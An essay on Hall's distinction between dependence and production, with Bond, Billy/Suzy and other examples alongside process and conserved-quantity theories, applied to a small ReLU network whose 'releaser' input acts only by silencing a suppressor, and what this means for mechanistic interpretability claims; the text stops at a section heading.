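# Dependence and Production Accounts of Causation, Applied to Inhibitory Pathways in Neural Networks

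## Suppressing a suppressor in a small neural network

Double prevention happens when one event prevents a second event that would have prevented a third. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), a missile is heading for Blofield's compound, where it would stop him from launching a cyber attack. James Bond shoots the missile down, and the attack goes ahead. Philosophers disagree about whether Bond caused the attack, since no energy passed from him to the attack, but it would not have happened without his shot.

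Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current language models and image classifiers, can contain the same arrangement, in which one part affects the output only by silencing another part that would have blocked it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how these networks compute their outputs, want to know which parts are responsible for a given output. This kind of part poses a problem for them because it counts as a cause on some accounts of causation and apparently not on others.

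### Particular events and counterfactuals

"Smoking causes cancer" is a general claim, which philosophers call a claim of type causation. It can be true even though many smokers never get cancer, and it leaves open whether smoking caused any particular patient's tumour. "The drought caused the famine" is a claim of token causation because it concerns one drought and one famine. (This sense of "token" is unrelated to the tokens of text that language models process.) The question about the silencing part is one of token causation: did its activity cause this output on this input, in this single run of the network?

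A counterfactual is a conditional about what would have happened if things had been otherwise. An example from Collins, Hall and Paul's *Counterfactuals and Causation* is that if someone had struck this glass, it would have shattered. A family of theories of causation starts from the idea that a blow caused a glass to shatter if, without the blow, the glass would not have shattered.

Whether a counterfactual is true depends on what one holds fixed. A match that would light if struck might not light if struck in a room without oxygen. For causal questions, Collins and colleagues suggest starting with the complete state of the world at the moment of the supposed cause and changing it only where the cause occurs, and only enough that the cause does not occur. The altered state then runs forward under the actual laws of nature. If the effect no longer occurs, it depended on the cause.

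A researcher can carry out this recipe on a neural network, whereas with a famine people have to argue about what the result would have been. The network's arithmetic serves as the laws, and the researcher can change one number halfway through a run, leave everything earlier as it was, and compute the rest. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, accordingly treat the entire graph of a network's computations as a causal graph, in which every part between input and output is a possible cause. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, phrase the question about a single case as "For this input, would changing A have changed B?" and warn that a yes for one input does not by itself carry over to other inputs.

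### Activations, weights and the ReLU function

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers using many small units. A unit's activation is the number it has on a given input. Units connect to later units, and each connection has a weight, which multiplies the activation that passes along it. The first unit excites the second if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. The second unit adds up the weighted activations it receives, adds a constant called its bias, and applies a simple function to the total. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed while the activations change from one input to the next.

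ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is one of the simplest of these functions. It leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. A unit that receives activations x₁ and x₂ through weights w₁ and w₂, with bias b, has the activation ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). A unit with a positive bias is therefore active even when it receives no activation from other units. Once the total has fallen below zero, further inhibition doesn't change the unit's activation, since totals of −1 and −100 both give 0.

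Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude use a more elaborate design, the transformer, whose standard form Barez, Wu and colleagues give in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. In each of its layers, attention heads move information between token positions, and a block of units much like those above works on every position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream. Because everything in the stream is a sum, one component can oppose another by adding a contribution in the opposite direction. At the end, the model converts the stream into logits, which are scores for which token is likely to come next (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, 2026). Single units in these models often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers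 tend to look instead for features, which are directions or units in the activations that stand for something recognisable, such as a dog or the colour red.

### The example network

None of that complexity is necessary to get the problem going. A network with two inputs will do:

- relay: d = ReLU(a)
- suppressor: s = ReLU(1 − k·c)
- output: y = ReLU(d − s)

The input a, the driver, excites the output through the relay d. The suppressor s has a bias of 1, so it is active by default, and it inhibits the output with a weight of −1. The other input, c, is the releaser. It connects only to the suppressor, which it inhibits with a weight of −k, where k = 2.

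Trained networks also contain neurons that, like the suppressor s, respond to the absence of something. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) show how to build such a neuron by giving it a negative weight from whatever detects the thing and positive input from elsewhere, so that it becomes active when the detector is inactive. In s, the bias provides the positive input, and the neuron responds to the absence of activity in the releaser.

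When the driver and the releaser are both on (a = 1 and c = 1), the relay is ReLU(1) = 1. The suppressor's total is 1 − 2·1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The output is ReLU(1 − 0) = 1.

When the releaser is switched off and the driver stays on, the relay is still 1. The suppressor's total is 1 − 0 = 1, so s = 1. The output drops to ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, even though the driver and the relay have the same values as before.

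If the driver is off instead and the releaser is on, the suppressor is again at 0, but the relay is also at 0, and the output is ReLU(0 − 0) = 0.

| Run | a | c | d | total into s | s | total into y | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Releaser off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver off | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

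The output is 1 only when the driver and the releaser are both on. When they are, turning off either one changes the output to 0, so they have the same status under the counterfactual test. Someone who could see only the columns for a, c and y would have no reason to treat them differently.

The test does not specify what it means for the releaser "not to occur". Zero is the natural choice in so small a network, but other values can give a different result. If c had been 0.5, the suppressor's total would have been exactly 0 and the output would still have been 1. If c had been 0.25, the suppressor and the output would both have been 0.5. The releaser therefore has twice the activation it needs, and weakening it slightly would make no difference. Researchers face this choice in real networks, where they may replace an activation with zero, with its average over many texts, or with its value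 on some other input. If c averaged 0.6 over a set of inputs, replacing it with that average would make the releaser appear to have no effect.

### Nothing arrives from the releaser

In the first run, the output's total was 1 from the relay minus 0 from the suppressor. The relay had passed along the driver's 1 unchanged, so the whole output came from a. The releaser contributed −2 to the suppressor's total, lowering it from 1 to −1, but the suppressor then passed on 0, so nothing that c sent reached y. Without the suppressor and the releaser, the last step would be the same sum with the same result, ReLU(1) = 1. But if c had been 0 with the suppressor in place, there would have been no output.

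The output depends on the releaser as much as on the driver, yet only the driver seems to have contributed anything to it. Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* distinguishes "dependence", which plainly holds between the releaser and the output, from "production", which seems to be missing.

One reply is that an unbroken path still runs from c to s to y, because the formula for y includes s even when s is 0. This describes the wiring correctly, and on some views of causation that may be enough. It is less convincing as a claim that something travels along the path, since y gets exactly the same input whether the releaser holds s at 0 or nothing ever excited s. Hesse and colleagues make the same observation about explanation methods that use only activations after ReLU. These methods cannot distinguish a concept that inhibits a neuron from one that simply fails to activate it, because both give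 zero. The disagreement is then about whether a connection can still make something a cause when nothing passes through it.

### What hangs on the answer

Explaining a model's output can require mentioning a releaser. For example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that let it answer a question by suppressing other features that make it decline by default. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes plain suppression in an image generator, where a feature that responds to the word "dog" seems to suppress the cat features.

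One way to explain the output is to list whatever added to it. For the example network, that list contains the driver and the relay, and it accounts for the output exactly. But it doesn't explain why the output might be 1 today and 0 tomorrow with a and d the same on both days. When the output is 0, the suppressor appears as a contribution of −1. When the output is 1, neither the suppressor nor the releaser appears, although the releaser is the only input that differs between the two days. The other way is to list everything whose absence would have made the output 0. That list includes the releaser but doesn't show that it works differently from the driver, so it would mislead someone who wanted to know what the output is made of.

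Hesse and colleagues encountered this problem in image classifiers. A network that has to tell an Irish setter from a Sussex spaniel can use the absence of a spaniel's snout as evidence for "setter". Attribution methods, which divide the credit for an output among its inputs, cannot credit a snout that is not in the picture. Their remedy is to compute attributions for "setter" on pictures of other dogs, where the spaniel's snout is present and receives a negative score. This shows that the snout counts against "setter", from which one infers that its absence allowed that answer in the original picture. The inference is counterfactual, and accounts of causation disagree about whether it makes the absent snout a cause of the original answer.

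The releaser is a cause of the output if causing something means making a difference to it. If causing means helping to produce the effect, or being connected to it by some physical process, the releaser seems not to be a cause, and one then has to decide whether that is a reason to deny that it is a cause or a reason to doubt the account.

The second question is what interpretability researchers commit themselves to when they claim to have found a mechanism. *Mechanistic?* (2024) points out that their field takes its name from causal mechanisms, and Barez and colleagues define a mechanism as the organisation of activations, units and transformations that "produce" a behaviour. The usual tests, however, measure dependence. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that the field takes counterfactual theories of causation for granted, since most of its causal methods change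 an activation and then look for a change in the output. In many networks, the parts that produce an output may well be the parts it depends on, and then the mismatch does no harm, but in the example network they are different parts. A researcher who tests by intervention will include the releaser in the mechanism, though it is far from clear that it belongs there by the usual definition.

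## Hall's two relations: dependence and production

Ned Hall thinks both sides of the dispute over cases like the releaser are right, because "cause" covers two relations and each side is describing a different one. Dependence is the counterfactual relation from the previous section, which Hall limits to wholly distinct events to exclude pairs in which one event is part of the other or follows from it by logic alone. Production holds when one event c helps to generate or bring about another event e. Hall defines production more exactly only near the end of the paper, and says he is much more confident in the distinction than in that definition.

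The case for the distinction starts from five theses about causation, all of which Hall accepts:

- Transitivity: a cause of one of e's causes is itself a cause of e.
- Locality: a chain of intermediate causes, unbroken in space and time, leads from every cause to its effect.
- Intrinsicness: whether a process is causal depends on what the process is like in itself and on the laws of nature, and its surroundings are irrelevant.
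- Dependence: if one event depends on another, wholly distinct event, then the other is a cause of it.
- Omissions: the failure of something to happen can be a cause, and it can be an effect.

No single relation can satisfy all five, Hall argues, in a world that contains a few ordinary cases of double prevention.

### Two rocks and a bottle

Counterfactual theories need Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness because they have trouble with backup causes. Corkum's *Is 'Cause' Ambiguous?* adapts a story from Hall in which Suzy throws a rock at a window and breaks it. Billy was about to throw too, but he sees her throw and holds back. The breaking does not depend on Suzy's throw, since Billy would have thrown if she hadn't. But once Billy has given up, the breaking depends on the flight of her rock, and the flight depends on her throw. So the usual repair, which assumes Transitivity, is to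 count c as a cause of e whenever a chain of dependences leads from c to e. Logicians call this extended relation the ancestral of dependence.

Dependence fails if Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at the target and Suzy's arrives a moment earlier. The breaking doesn't depend on her rock at any point in its flight, because Billy's rock is right behind it. Yet her throw clearly broke the target and his did not. This is Hall's standard case of production without dependence.

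Suzy's throw can cause the breakage even when no detail of the breakage depends on it. In a variant that came from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, Billy throws a Smart Rock, which has sensors, a computer and its own propulsion. If Suzy's rock strayed at all, the Smart Rock would cause exactly the same breakage at exactly the same time. Suzy's aim is good, so the Smart Rock never intervenes and her rock causes the breakage. Hall uses the case to answer the reply that her throw at least affected exactly when and how the breakage happened.

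One way to distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's is to appeal to Locality, since a continuous chain of events runs from her hand to the broken glass. Another is to appeal to Intrinsicness, since her throw and its flight are just like those on a day when Billy stays at home, and on that day the breaking would have depended on them. David Lewis, the best-known defender of counterfactual theories, took the second approach.

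### Billy, Suzy and Enemy

In one of Hall's examples, Suzy is flying a bomber towards a target, with Billy escorting her in a fighter. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot, and Suzy bombs the target. If Billy had not fired, the enemy would have shot Suzy down, so the bombing depends on Billy's shot. Anyone who accepts Dependence must therefore call the shot a cause of the bombing. Hall found by informal polling that people disagree about whether it is a cause, so he argues from the consequences of calling it one.

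Locality is the first thesis to fail. The fight takes place hundreds of miles from Suzy, and no force or signal from it reaches her. If the shot is a cause of the bombing, it acts at a distance in both space and time. Hall objects that this makes action at a distance far too easy to achieve. Under the classical laws for perfectly elastic collisions, one collision can prevent a second that would have prevented a third, and nobody thinks those laws permit action at a distance.

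Hall argues that omissions, such as Enemy's failures to approach, aim and fire, do not form a chain that fills the gap between the shot and the bombing. Even if absences have locations, he says, these lie along the route on which Enemy would have met Suzy. If she would have swerved on seeing Enemy, that route does not cross the one she actually flew.

This answer does not carry over well to the example network of the previous section. The suppressor's inactivity has a definite location between the releaser and the output, and fixed connections lead into and out of it. So Locality poses less of a problem for counting the releaser as a cause than for counting Billy as one, provided that a unit's inactivity can be a link in a causal chain. The other two conflicts do carry over.

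To show the conflict with Intrinsicness, Hall adds that Enemy was waiting for radio orders from home base, which was going to order him to shoot down the nearest suitable target, Suzy. A second scenario has the same laws and an exact duplicate of every event in the bombing's causal history from the shot onwards (Suzy's flight, the shot, the bullets, the explosion), but the distant home base was going to order Enemy to return. Here Enemy is no danger to Suzy, and the shot makes no difference to the bombing. By Intrinsicness, the shot must be a cause in both scenarios or in neither.

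The only way to avoid this problem is to say that the list of causes was incomplete and should have included home base's monitoring of Enemy and its officers' intentions. Hall thinks this is ridiculous, since those things are merely part of why the bombing depended on the shot. A similar problem arises if someone has hidden a bomb under Enemy's seat that would have gone off seconds later. The events in the original list stay the same, but the bombing no longer depends on the shot.

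In the example network, the suppressor's bias corresponds to home base. If the bias were 0 instead of 1, the suppressor's value would be 0 whatever the releaser's value. The driver, releaser, relay, suppressor and output would still have the values 1, 1, 1, 0 and 1, but the output would no longer depend on the releaser.

### A unit that makes a threat and removes it

Hall's argument about Transitivity adds that Enemy's alarm clock went off that morning. Without the alarm, Enemy would have missed the patrol and Billy would have had nobody to shoot at, so the shot depends on the alarm. The bombing depends on the shot, so Transitivity and Dependence together imply that the alarm is a cause of the bombing, though all it did was put Enemy in a position both to threaten Suzy and to be stopped.

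A small change to the example network reproduces this. Let a new unit t excite both the releaser and a helper unit u, and let u replace the suppressor's bias:

- releaser: c = ReLU(t)
- helper: u = ReLU(t)
- suppressor: s = ReLU(u − 2c)

The driver stays on throughout and the output is still ReLU(d − s).

| Run | t | u | c | total into s | s | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t on | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
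| t on, releaser held at 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| t off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The releaser depends on t, and the output depends on the releaser, as the second row shows. But the output is 1 whether t is on or off. t excites the suppressor through the helper and blocks it through the releaser, so without intervention this part of the network never affects the output. It seems plainly wrong to call t a cause of the output. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* (Gallow 2018) gives an everyday example with the same structure, in which a boulder comes loose above a hiker, who sees it coming, jumps aside and survives. The boulder's coming loose did not cause the hiker to survive.

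A counterfactual theorist could respond by giving up Transitivity, but the theory would then no longer count Suzy's throw as a cause when Billy held back.

Causation by omission raises the same problem. Enemy's absence from Suzy's airspace is a clear example, and like Billy's shot, it has no connecting chain to the bombing. Hall therefore divides the theses between two causal relations. Dependence and Omissions are true of the relation of dependence, which need not be transitive, local or intrinsic. Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness are true of production. Billy's shot causes the bombing only in the dependence sense, and Suzy's winning throw causes the breakage only in the production sense.

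Hall also applies the distinction between dependence and production to a puzzle of Jonathan Bennett's, in which heavy rain in April saves a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. Without the rain there would have been no June fire, yet it sounds absurd to say that rain caused a fire. Hall treats the rain as a double preventer, because it prevented a May fire that would have prevented the June fire by destroying the timber. On his account, the June fire depends on the rain but was not produced by it.

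### Hall's analysis of production

Hall thinks that dependence needs no further analysis but that production does, because it would otherwise look like an unexplained extra. His proposed analysis of production assumes deterministic laws and rules out causes that come after their effects or act across a gap in time.

A set S of events that all occur at one time is sufficient for a later event e if e follows from the laws, together with the premises that every member of S occurs and that nothing else occurs at that time. S is minimally sufficient if it is sufficient and no proper subset of it is. Only genuine events can belong to S, so an omission can never be a producer.

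Hall starts from the idea that when exactly one set of events at a given time is minimally sufficient for e, its members are the producers of e at that time. When there is a backup, there is more than one such set, because Suzy's throw alone would be sufficient and so would Billy's. In the bombing case, the idea gives the result Hall wants, that Billy's shot does not produce the bombing. If only Suzy's flight were present at the moment of the shot, the bombing would still happen, because Enemy would be absent too.

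But a minimally sufficient set can leave out a producer or include a neuron that produces nothing. In one of Hall's networks, neuron a helps to fire d, which helps to fire e, but the only minimally sufficient set for e is {c}. In another, c leads to e through d but also starts a process that would prevent e if a did not block it. The minimally sufficient set is therefore {a, c}, even though a only blocks that process.

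Hall's remedy is to demand that the producers found by looking directly from e to an earlier time agree with those found by tracing back step by step. Let S₀ be the minimally sufficient set for e at an earlier time and S₁ the one at a later time, still before e. There are two constraints:

1. For each member of S₁ there is exactly one minimally sufficient set at the earlier time.
2. Pooling those sets gives S₀, with nothing missing and nothing left over.

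An event e has a pure causal history back to some earlier time if there is exactly one minimally sufficient set for e at every moment in between, and these sets meet both constraints. Many events have no pure causal history, often because something in their surroundings interferes. Hall uses Intrinsicness to cover these cases. He counts c as a proximate cause of e if both belong to a structure of events that matches another structure, possible under the same laws, consisting of a duplicate of e and that duplicate's pure causal history. Production is the ancestral of proximate causation, so c produces e if a chain of proximate causes leads from c to e.

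This settles the case of the two rocks. If Billy had stayed at home, the breakage would have had a pure causal history containing Suzy's throw, and her actual throw matches the one in that history. Billy's throw has no such match, because the corresponding history would have to include his rock hitting the target, which never happened. The match for Suzy isn't perfect, because Billy's rock exerts a tiny gravitational pull on hers, and Hall admits that he hasn't resolved how close a match has to be. Neural networks often avoid this difficulty, since two networks can contain exactly the same numbers.

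### The driver and the releaser on this analysis

The analysis applies to the example network if each layer counts as a moment, the network's arithmetic as the laws, and a unit's being active as an event. The connections and the suppressor's bias are part of the fixed background. The run analyzed here has both the driver and the releaser on.

At the input layer, neither unit is enough without the other, so the one minimally sufficient set is {a, c}.

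At the next layer, the only active unit is the relay, d. If d alone is active, the output is ReLU(1 − 0) = 1, and if nothing is active, the output is 0, so the minimally sufficient set is {d}.

Since d = ReLU(a), the driver alone is sufficient for the relay, so the relay's minimally sufficient set is {a}. Pooling gives {a}, but the input layer's set was {a, c}, so the second constraint fails, as it does in Hall's network with the blocked threat. The output therefore has no pure causal history in this network, and one has to look for a match.

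A network without the suppressor supplies it. In that network, the output is ReLU(d). The minimally sufficient sets are {a} and {d}, tracing the relay back gives {a}, and both constraints hold. In both networks, the driver, relay and output have the value 1 and the same connections between them. The driver and the relay are therefore proximate causes of the output in the original network, and so they produce it.

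No network does the same for the releaser. A matching history would have to pass through the middle layer, where the relay is the only active unit, so the releaser would have to belong to the relay's minimally sufficient set, but it has no connection to the relay. (The match has to include connections, because otherwise one could choose a network in which the releaser excites the relay. Hall counts the presence of a connection as an event, though he usually doesn't mention it.) A chain of proximate causes doesn't make the releaser a producer either, because the releaser acts only on the suppressor, and the suppressor's inactivity is an omission. Of the two, then, only the driver is a producer.

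One could also treat the bias as a separate event. Keeping only the driver in the input layer would then remove the bias too, leaving the suppressor at 0 and the output at 1. The minimally sufficient set would be {a}, and the driver would be a producer without needing a match. The analysis treats the bombing this way, with Enemy in the role of the bias.

This verdict can change because a ReLU unit can be partly active, whereas Hall's neurons either fire or don't. Suppose the releaser is at 0.25, so that the suppressor and the output are both at 0.5. The suppressor is then active, so it counts as an event. The relay on its own would give an output of 1, so the minimally sufficient set for an output of exactly 0.5 is {d, s}. The relay needs the driver, and the suppressor's value of 0.5 needs the releaser, so tracing back from both gives {a, c}, the same as the input layer's set. Both constraints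 hold, so the releaser is a producer of the output. It stops being one when it is strong enough to silence the suppressor completely.

That is an odd result. One way to avoid it is to ask only what produced the output's being active at all. At the middle layer, the relay is enough for that. But then whether the releaser is a producer depends on how finely one describes the effect.

Whether an input counts as a producer also depends on how finely one describes the network. Hall discusses a neuron that works as an AND gate, firing if and only if both of its inputs fire. Both inputs seem to produce its firing. But a finer description shows several smaller neurons inside, and one of the inputs works by double prevention. The example network is an AND gate of this kind. Drawn as a single unit with inputs a and c, it has no middle layer to trace back through, so the analysis counts both the driver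 and the releaser as producers. Hall accepts this and says that judgments about production are relative to a level of description set by context. This is a problem for anyone studying a trained network, since researchers choose the units in which they describe it and could change the answer by merging two of them.

### One relation or two

Many philosophers would prefer a single concept of causation and see having two as a serious drawback. Hall thinks they mistake a good working method for evidence. It makes sense to look for one concept first, just as someone who has lost their keys should first search the tidy, sunlit half of the room, where searching is easy. But an easier search is no evidence that the keys are there, or that there is only one concept. Hall doesn't object if critics prefer to speak of two kinds of causation, as long as they agree that the kinds need different analyses.

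Corkum objects more specifically to Hall's claim that "causation" means different things for production and dependence. An ambiguous word makes a bad joke when one occurrence has to carry two meanings, as in "The mood here and the piano are heavy." If "cause" were ambiguous between production and dependence, "The bomber caused the bombing, and the fighter did too" ought to sound like that, but it sounds fine. This objection seems right, but it doesn't count against there being two relations, which Corkum takes for granted. Corkum suggests that "cause" has one meaning, and that the question people are trying to answer at that point in a conversation determines which relation is relevant.

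Others keep the contrast but give both relations a single basis. Strevens proposes that there is one causal "stuff", which people can describe more concretely or more abstractly. Quillien, Bramley and Lucas, in *Productive causation and compositionality*, argue from psychology that counterfactuals can explain both relations if people imagine parts of a system disconnected as well as in a different state. In their experiments, such imagined disconnections affected people's causal judgments even when the equations for the system stayed the same. In the example network, if the connection from the suppressor to the output is cut, the output still depends on the driver but no longer on the releaser. This draws Hall's line between the two counterfactually, using the same suppressor-free network.

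Gallow's proposal bears most directly on the problem of merged units. Gallow defines production as an unbroken sequence of variables that have all departed from their default states. He then defines causation by weakening production just enough that leaving inessential variables out of the model does not change what counts as a cause. Production is therefore sufficient but not necessary for causation.

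Whether the releaser is a producer then depends on which states count as defaults. Gallow describes a neuron's default as the state in which it remains unless some other neuron acts on it, and for the neurons in these examples that is always dormancy. The suppressor in the example network, however, has a bias that keeps it at 1 unless the releaser acts, so by that description its default is 1 and a value of 0 is a departure from it. The sequence from releaser to suppressor to output is then unbroken, and the releaser is a producer. If 0 is the default for every unit, the sequence breaks at the suppressor.

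Hall's analysis depends on the same choice. It excluded the releaser as a producer because it counted a silent suppressor as an omission. If the suppressor's falling silent were an event, the middle layer's minimally sufficient set would include that event, and tracing back from it would lead to the releaser, which would then be a producer. Units with positive biases are common enough in trained networks that this choice needs a justification beyond the habit of treating zero activation as the absence of an event.

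The philosopher James Woodward also prefers one concept, but bases it on what one can change by intervening. In a passage quoted and criticised in *Confusion and Bad Arguments in the Conceptual Analysis of Causation* (De Vreese and Weber, 2008), he calls Billy's firing "straightforwardly a cause" of the bombing and compares it to how the bacterium E. coli switches on the genes for digesting lactose. A repressor protein normally blocks those genes. A substance formed from lactose inactivates the repressor, and the cell makes the enzymes. Biologists readily call this substance a cause. De Vreese and Weber reply that biologists also call the arrangement "negative control", as opposed to the "positive control" in which a substance acts on the genes directly, so they do mark Hall's distinction. Both observations seem correct. The terminology shows that biologists care about how a cause works,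 but they could still think that both kinds of control involve causes in the same sense.

The opposite way to have one concept is to keep production and deny that dependence is causation. In *Production, not Dependence*, Abrams holds that causing is making something happen, and that dependence belongs to the theory of explanation. On this view, a releaser can be part of the causal explanation of an output without being one of its causes, and those who count omissions as causes, or believe in two kinds of causation, confuse causing with explaining. Hall agrees that production is the more central notion, since people hesitate to call Billy's shot a cause but readily call Suzy's throw one. But Hall thinks dependence plays too much of causation's role in explanation and decision to be anything other than causation, and that omissions, if they can be causes at all, can be causes only through dependence.

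Abrams claims that the facts about what produces what determine which things depend on which. The example network raises some doubt about this. When the driver and releaser are on, the driver produces the relay's activity, which produces the output, whether or not the suppressor is present. Yet the output depends on the releaser only if the suppressor is present. This dependence requires the suppressor's bias and its connection to the output, neither of which produces anything in this run. Abrams could answer that they would produce something if the releaser were off, and that this is part of the network's productive structure. That is a fair reply, but it means that the structure already includes facts about what would happen in other circumstances, which is what the counterfactual theorist wanted to start from.

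Even someone who accepts two relations might doubt that the theses divide as Hall says. The arguments show that Dependence and Omissions each conflict with Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness. They don't show that Dependence and Omissions describe the same relation, or that the other three belong together, so there might be three or four kinds of causation. Hall accepts this objection and treats the division as a working hypothesis. Hall keeps it because it is the simplest division that the conflicts allow, and because of a hunch that causation by omission can be nothing more than dependence.

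De Vreese and Weber read Hall as claiming that C causes E if and only if E depends on C or C produces E. In the 2008 paper they call Hall's method sound, since Hall aims to describe how people use "cause" and treats their judgments as evidence, but they leave open whether the result is true. They mention a counterexample from Francis Longworth, in which Billy is driving steadily along an empty highway when a drunk driver runs a red light and hits the side of his car. The accident depends on Billy's driving, and his driving helps to produce it, yet few people would call his driving a cause. Hall could reply that people mention only the striking causes, as when they blame a forest fire on lightning and not on oxygen. Hall is analyzing the inclusive notion of cause, which counts the oxygen too.

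*Conceptual Analysis of Causation and Theoretical Utility in Everyday Contexts* (Weber and De Vreese, 2009) argues that "dependence or production" cannot define the everyday word "cause", because ordinary speakers select causes by standards that shift with the setting, and no firm rules govern the selection. If nobody waters the plants, people blame the gardener and not Queen Elizabeth, though the plants would have lived had she watered them. A judge may hold only the most immediate cause of an injury responsible. "Dependence or production" can therefore be at most a necessary condition. If neither relation holds, C is not a cause, but if one does, C may or may not be a cause. The releaser meets this condition, which does not settle whether it is a cause. Even the claim that the condition is necessary has a problem case, raised by Hall, in which a second escort would have shot Enemy down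 if Billy had not.

Weber and De Vreese also report that by 2006 Hall had rejected the project of fitting definitions to intuitions about cases, and wanted philosophers to judge an account of causation by its theoretical usefulness. They agree, and their examples suggest that different purposes call for different concepts. For the releaser, the question then becomes what a researcher could do with a notion of production that excludes it, rather than whether people would call it a cause.

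## Causal processes and conserved quantities

Hall's analysis excluded the releaser from the producers only because it treated a silent suppressor as an omission. Process theories of causation seem to avoid that choice. They require a physical process to connect a cause with its effect, so whether the releaser is a cause should depend on whether such a process connects it to the output.

### The ball and the spot of light

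Wesley Salmon began, in a 1984 book, by distinguishing things that carry causal influence from things that only appear to. *Causality without Counterfactuals* (Salmon 1994) illustrates the distinction with a spotlight rotating in the middle of a circular building. The spot of light travelling around the wall resembles a thrown ball, since it keeps its shape and moves smoothly. But the ball's position depends on where it was a moment earlier, whereas each position of the spot comes from a fresh pulse of light from the lamp. With a strong enough lamp and a distant enough wall, the spot can even move faster than light. This is consistent with relativity because the speed limit applies only to causal processes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* explains. Applying the limit therefore requires a way to distinguish causal processes from cases like the moving spot.

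Salmon called a process causal if it can transmit a mark, meaning that the mark is present at every later point without further intervention. A ball scuffed in mid-air stays scuffed until it lands, and a pulse of light that passes through a red filter on its way to a wall stays red from there on. But if someone holds the filter against the wall while a white spot of light sweeps along the wall, the spot turns red at the filter and white again just beyond, so it does not transmit the mark. On Salmon's account, two processes interact causally when they meet and both remain changed afterward.

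A scratch on one of Billy's bullets ends up in the wreckage of Enemy's plane and never reaches Suzy's bombs, so the mark theory doesn't connect the shot to the bombing. How the theory applies to the example network is less clear. With the driver and the releaser both at 1, raising the driver to 1.2 raises the relay and the output to 1.2, so the mark is present at every stage. Raising the releaser to 1.2 instead lowers the suppressor's total from −1 to −1.4, but ReLU turns both totals into 0, so the mark disappears. However, Salmon asked what a process *can* transmit, and the releaser can transmit a bigger mark. Lowering it to 0.25 raises the suppressor from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the output from 1 to 0.5. Unless a mark must keep the same form from stage to stage, as the driver's does, or meet some similar restriction, the mark theory doesn't clearly exclude the releaser.

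Nancy Cartwright pointed out to Salmon a more general problem with the theory. Suppose someone fits a red lens to the lamp a few nanoseconds before the spot reaches the filter at the wall. The spot turns red at the filter and stays red, so it seems to have transmitted a mark. To exclude this case, Salmon had to require that the spot would have stayed white if nobody had marked it at the wall, which is a counterfactual condition. Philip Kitcher then argued that the counterfactuals were central to the theory and that it could do without the processes. Froeyman, in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories*, likewise concludes that the mark theory collapses into a counterfactual theory.

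### Energy, momentum and charge

An older proposal, Fair's *Causation and the flow of energy* (1979), avoids marks by identifying causation with the transfer of energy or momentum, in the physicist's sense. A causes B if, when both are described in physical terms, some of the energy or momentum in B came from A. Fair offered this as a programme and admitted that fully explaining how John's anger caused him to hit Bill would have to wait for a complete science. Billy's shot transfers energy to Enemy but none to the bombing, so by the main definition it isn't a cause of the bombing, though Fair extended the account to include omissions.

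Phil Dowe generalised the idea in *Wesley Salmon's Process Theory of Causality and the Conserved Quantity Theory* (1992). A conserved quantity is one whose total stays the same in a system that exchanges none of it with its surroundings. Mass-energy, linear momentum and electric charge are Dowe's examples. An object's world line is the path it traces through space and time. Dowe's theory then has two definitions:

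- A causal process is the world line of an object that has some conserved quantity.
- A causal interaction happens where world lines cross and the objects exchange some of a conserved quantity.

An exchange requires a conserved quantity to change in at least one incoming and at least one outgoing process, in amounts governed by the conservation law. In *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, Dowe applies this to a rock thrown through a window. The rock carries momentum from the hand to the glass, where it exchanges momentum with the window. A shadow has a shape and a speed but no energy or momentum of its own, so it is not a causal process. No chain of such processes and interactions connects Billy's shot to the bombing. Dowe calls cases like this "quasi-causation", which is not strictly causation.

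In 1994 Salmon gave up marks and adopted most of Dowe's theory. The ability to carry a mark now seemed to be only a symptom that a process was transmitting a conserved quantity. Salmon valued the theory above all for dispensing with counterfactuals. Suppose a hard-hit baseball and a nitrogen molecule strike a window at almost the same moment, and the window breaks. Salmon identifies the baseball as the cause by comparing momenta, without relying on the claim that the molecule alone wouldn't have broken the window. The flying pieces have far more momentum than the molecule brought in, and about as much as the baseball did.

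Salmon changed Dowe's definition of a process by requiring the process to transmit the quantity, which means having it at every stage without exchanging any of it along the way. Merely having the quantity is not enough, because there is energy at every point on the wall that the spot of light passes, although each patch of wall gets that energy from the lamp. The amount must also be nonzero, because otherwise a shadow would qualify by having an electric charge of zero. A referee pointed out that one could define a quantity called "electric charge plus seventeen", which would be seventeen for a shadow. Salmon answered that a suitable quantity must have a natural zero, as temperature has in absolute zero.

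Activation is not a conserved quantity, because nothing in the network's arithmetic keeps its total constant. If it were conserved, a suppressor at 0 would transmit nothing by Salmon's definition, and this would be a natural zero, since a ReLU unit cannot go lower. Dowe's definition of a process doesn't require a nonzero amount, so the suppressor might still count as a process. But it would exchange nothing with the output, whose total is 1 with or without it, so the chain from the releaser would break one step later. Both versions would count the driver as a cause but not the releaser.

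### Zeros and ones on a chip

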